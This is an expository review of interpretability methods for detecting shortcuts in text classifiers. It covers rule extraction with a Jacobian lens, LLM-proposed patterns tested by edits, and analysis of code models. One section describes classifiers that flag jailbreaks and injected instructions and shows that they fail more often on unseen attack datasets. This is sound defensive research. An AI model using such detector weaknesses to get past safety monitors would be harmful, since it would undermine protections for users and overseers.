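Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, look for a short rule that reproduces a classifier's verdicts. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for six yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or toxic comments. They then applied the same steps to each classifier:

1. Run the classifier on example texts. At every token and in each of the last ten layers, translate the internal state into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, and keep the three words with the highest scores.
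2. For each text, record only whether a word came up anywhere. Each word becomes a yes-or-no variable. Leave out words that name the task or its labels, such as "spam".
3. Discard variables that come up in fewer than 3% of texts. Rank the others by how well they separate the classifier's two verdicts, and keep the top 16.
4. Fit a short rule to the classifier's verdicts. One version joins up to five conditions with "and" and "or". The other is a scorecard, in which each variable adds or subtracts points and a total above zero means "yes".
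5. Freeze the rule and measure its fidelity on new texts.

A language model normally converts only its final layer's state into words. Gao and colleagues used a "Jacobian lens" to do the same for earlier layers. The lens uses 1,000 Wikipedia passages to estimate how a change in one layer typically affects the final layer, then applies the model's own conversion.

The third step ranks variables by a simple difference in frequency. If "click" comes up in 80% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and in 10% of the others, the gap is 70 percentage points. A rule that labels a message spam whenever "click" comes up would match 80% of the classifier's spam verdicts and 90% of its other verdicts, or 85% on average. The best average that any single variable can reach is 50% plus half its gap, so the ranking reflects how well each variable would do alone. The ranking ignores overlap between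 variables, but this lowered fidelity only slightly in a test with two variables, where the top two gave an average fidelity of 81.1%, compared with 82.1% for the best pair found by exhaustive search.

The table gives the fidelity of scorecards on new texts. For the last column, the team ran the same procedure on words that actually occur in the text.

| Task | Always the more common verdict | One variable | 16 variables | 16 literal words |
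|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2% | 69.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formal language | 51.5% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 53.7% | 76.7% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

On five of the six tasks, one internal variable describes the classifier better than 16 literal words do. The exception is sarcasm, where a single variable is barely better than always giving the more common verdict, and 64 variables reach only 82.8% fidelity. For spam, the words in the message are nearly enough to describe the classifier, so internal states add little. On four of the tasks, 16 variables also gave a fidelity of 77% to 95% for five other language models with up to about four billion parameters.

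### Following the classifier into its errors

The six classifiers made 281 errors on the test texts, and the 16-variable rules reproduced 66.2% of them. These errors are the cases that matter most in a shortcut audit. Rules based on literal words reproduced 50.9%, about what random guessing would achieve with two labels. The published figures imply that the 16-variable rules agreed with the classifiers about 90% of the time where the classifiers were right. As with the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted, the match on the errors is much weaker than the good overall score suggests.

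Even the 66.2% may overstate how well the rules capture each classifier's own faults. Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the points to the correct labels instead of the classifier's verdicts. The refitted rules still reproduced 63.7% of the 281 errors, only seven fewer than the rules fitted to the verdicts. Many of the shared errors may therefore come from texts that are hard to classify, or from variables that mislead any rule built on them.

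### A variable's name is not its meaning

On average, only 9.8% of a variable's activations occurred in texts that contained the word it is named after, so a rule with the variables "amazing", "bad" and "worse" should not be read as a statement about those words. In a tweet calling a film "soooo bad", for example, the lens produced "amazing" at the word "soooo", where the variable apparently responds to emphasis. In the scorecard, "amazing" counted towards a positive verdict, but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it.

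A variable's name is only the vocabulary word that scores highest after an approximate translation, and the vocabulary may have no word for what the state represents. The absence of a variable is just as easy to misread. "Not bad" in one of these rules means only that the lens did not produce "bad" anywhere, so the text does not necessarily express approval.

When the team ignored every activation that coincided with the printed word and refitted the rules, average fidelity was almost unchanged at 88.6%. When they used only the coinciding activations, it was 63.3%. Punctuation marks also carry some of the information. For toxic comments, fidelity fell from 90.5% to 84.7% when the team ignored all positions without letters or digits.

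Readable variable names don't indicate that a rule is more faithful. Translating the variables without the correction for later layers produced complete English words for only 24 of 64. The rest were word fragments, such as "erci", or pieces of text in other scripts. Yet these rules had a slightly higher average fidelity on the same four tasks, 90.8% against 89.9% with the correction. An analyst who finds a suspicious name in a rule therefore has to look at the texts that activate the variable before calling it a shortcut.

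Gao and colleagues tested whether the variables at least identify words that affect the classifier's score. In each suitable text, they took the variable with the largest effect on the rule's total and deleted the words where the lens had produced it. The score moved in the predicted direction in about 61% of texts, compared with about 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. A deletion can change several variables at once and leave an ungrammatical sentence.

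A further experiment shows that a rule can agree with a classifier more often without explaining it better. The team trained another small network to predict the 16 variables, which record the classifier's internal states, from the text alone, then applied the frozen rule to its predictions. The network got all 16 right on only 18% of texts, but the rule's average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. Training the network to match the classifier's verdicts as well raised fidelity to 93.3% but made its predictions of the variables less accurate.

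### Proposing shortcuts and testing them

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start from suspected shortcuts instead of the whole decision. Their main task is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier research had shown that classifiers trained on MNLI often choose "entailment" when the sentences share many words and "contradiction" when the second contains a negation. The method should therefore find at least these two shortcuts:

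1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each as a line of program code that returns true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs it if not.
2. **Filter.** Software runs the tests on 5,000 examples and keeps patterns associated with a label. The association has to appear again in a separate part of the data. On MNLI, removing duplicates and faulty tests reduced 625 suggestions to 172, from which the statistics selected ten.
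3. **Screen.** Among examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, the classifier must choose the associated label unusually often.
4. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The test from the first step confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.
5. **Compare.** A pattern counts as in use if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant.

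The filter measures association by the odds ratio. If 60 of 100 pairs with a pattern are contradictions, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 30 of 100 pairs without it are contradictions, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.43, or 3.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020, and trained each three times. Nine of the ten patterns proved to be in use in BERT and six in RoBERTa. These are five of the ten:

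| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability (BERT) | In use in BERT | In use in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 points | Yes | No |
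| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | No | No |

The last pattern has the highest odds ratio but failed the test in both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. Their claim is right, but this pattern is a poor example of it. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed. It failed because 27 edited pairs were too few for a reliable result. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence, because the same edits affected one model and hardly affected the other.

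Retraining gave separate evidence that the patterns matter. The team retrained BERT on data balanced using the patterns, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which relying on word overlap often gives the wrong answer. The best method raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by at most 1.2 points.

### What an edit can change besides the pattern

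In one example from the study, about temples in Nepal, the first sentence says that Hindu and Buddhist temples may both be pagodas, and the second denies this "because no one knows this construction style". The edit deleted the word "all" twice from the first sentence and replaced the negative words in the second with "cannot" and "unknown". The sentences still contradict each other, but the edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, so a change in the verdict would not show which of them mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured effect is therefore an upper limit for each pattern.

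Edits can also change the correct label. A reviewer read 100 accepted edits, 50 to sentence pairs and 50 to online comments, and judged that 94 had kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were in sentence pairs, such as one where "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten weakened a contradiction, and BERT correctly lowered the probability of contradiction by 60 points in those cases, the average would fall by six points without any shortcut. That is close to the smallest effects that counted as use of a pattern. RoBERTa's probabilities stayed steady under the same edits, which makes this explanation less likely for the patterns on which the two models differ. Edits to code can avoid the problem, because consistent renaming preserves a flaw and no one has to judge whether the label still holds.

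In a test on two datasets of film reviews, with one trained BERT model for each, the method found no pattern that the models used. The filter selected ten patterns in each dataset, nearly all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough edited examples to test five patterns on the first dataset and eight on the second, and none passed. The average fall was 0.3 points on the first and 0.7 on the second.

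Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task is about words of praise and blame. But the result does not show that BERT ignores these words. An edit has to keep the review negative, so it may replace "terrible" with another negative word that is not on the list. A classifier that only counted negative words could therefore pass the same test.

The test for toxic comments gave the opposite result. It found that both models used all ten patterns when the edits removed several at a time, and that BERT still used nine when they were removed one at a time. Six of the patterns contain words for religious, ethnic or other groups, the kind of correlation that Bell and Wang describe as harmful. But the largest effect, a fall of about 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot". Insults are a core feature of toxicity, just as praise is of a positive review. The procedure can show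 that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

### One rule for everything or one test per suspicion

Gao and colleagues describe the whole decision, so they can report an overall fidelity score. Ravuru and Srivastava test suspected shortcuts individually and report no overall score, so the nine patterns they confirmed could account for most of BERT's predictions or only a few.

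Each pattern in *UNMASK* is defined by code, so its meaning is exact. The code for "negation in the second sentence" lists the words that count as negation, and anyone can run it on a new example. The variables in *J-Miner* have readable names, but their meaning is uncertain, and calculating them requires access to the classifier's internal states. An outside auditor often has only the classifier's verdicts and probabilities, which are enough for the edit test.

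The two methods also miss different things. A 16-variable rule can leave out a shortcut that affects few texts, much as a pruned decision tree can. Patterns written as code cannot easily express topic or style, and a shortcut that the language model never generates goes untested. The choice of language model seems to matter only a little. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, it generated nine of the ten original patterns, although its final list left out two of the more complex ones.

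### Holding out whole datasets

A third way to find shortcuts is to check which parts of a classifier depend on a single source of data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules, and instructions hidden in emails or documents that an AI agent reads. The training data consisted of about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could usually predict a prompt's label by recognising which dataset it came from.

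The classifiers were simple linear models that read a language model's internal state at the end of the prompt. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin also held out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out, after merging two very similar datasets. The table compares the ROC AUC for the two methods:

| Language model | Same datasets in training and testing | Whole dataset held out |
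|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. With Llama, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on a collection of attempts to extract a password, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another dataset. Removing a dataset may also remove the only examples of one kind of attack, so shortcuts are not the only possible cause. Accuracy on the two datasets of directly harmful requests was 71.1% when the classifier could learn from one of them, but 44.6% when Fomin held out both. Part of the drop in AUC may also come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, since the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

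Fomin used sparse autoencoders to find the features that depend on a particular dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features, here about 47 out of 131,072. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable concept, which they infer from the texts that activate it most.

Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features, then retrained it without each dataset in turn and watched how the weights changed:

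retention of a feature = lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.8 without dataset A and 0.4 without dataset B, its retention is 0.4 / 2.0, or 0.2. Most of its weight came from dataset B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) were for Gemma.

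These figures depend strongly on the cut-off. Llama's share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so comparing the two classes would have made them look like good evidence. Only the retraining showed that their weight depended on one dataset.

Retention is still weaker evidence than an edit or a deletion. A linear model can divide weight among features that carry the same information, and the division may shift when the training data changes, even if the classifier still uses that information. When Fomin removed all 14 features, the average AUC on held-out datasets that contained both classes fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the loss on new datasets. Jacobs and colleagues' intrusion detector likewise kept nearly all its accuracy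 after they removed the most obvious shortcuts.

The 14 features also belong to the classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features, not the main classifier shown in the table. This classifier is easier to interpret, but the main one may not rely on the same shortcuts. The main classifier took the raw internal state of a later layer as input and had an AUC of 0.912 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.838 for the sparse-autoencoder classifier.

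Information about a prompt's source may be hard to separate from information about its intent. A linear model identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using raw internal states, and 97% using sparse-autoencoder features. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw states that best distinguished the datasets, hoping to leave only the signs of malice. This lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34, so the removed directions carried useful evidence about some attacks.

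### Named groups inside models of code

Sharma and colleagues examined three models of code, including CodeBERT, on 30,000 programs. For each layer, they sorted the internal states at each token into 350 groups by similarity and had a language model name the groups. One group held mathematical functions such as `abs`, `max` and `floor`. Another held variable names ending in "1", such as `tab1` and `sum1`.

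Integrated gradients might give a high score to the symbol `<` without showing whether the model treats it as a comparison between two numbers, a bracket around a type or the opening of a section of PHP code. The group containing the symbol's internal state can indicate which. In a user study on recognising programming languages, adding the groups improved ratings of the explanations by 37 percentage points over integrated gradients alone.

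In the last layer of CodeBERT, 33% of the groups consisted largely of tokens that begin with the same letters. The share was 37% after fine-tuning to detect compilation errors, but only 12% after fine-tuning to recognise programming languages. Information about spelling is therefore still available in the last layer, where a classifier could use it as a shortcut. Showing that a classifier does so would require a rule or an edit that connects the groups to its predictions.
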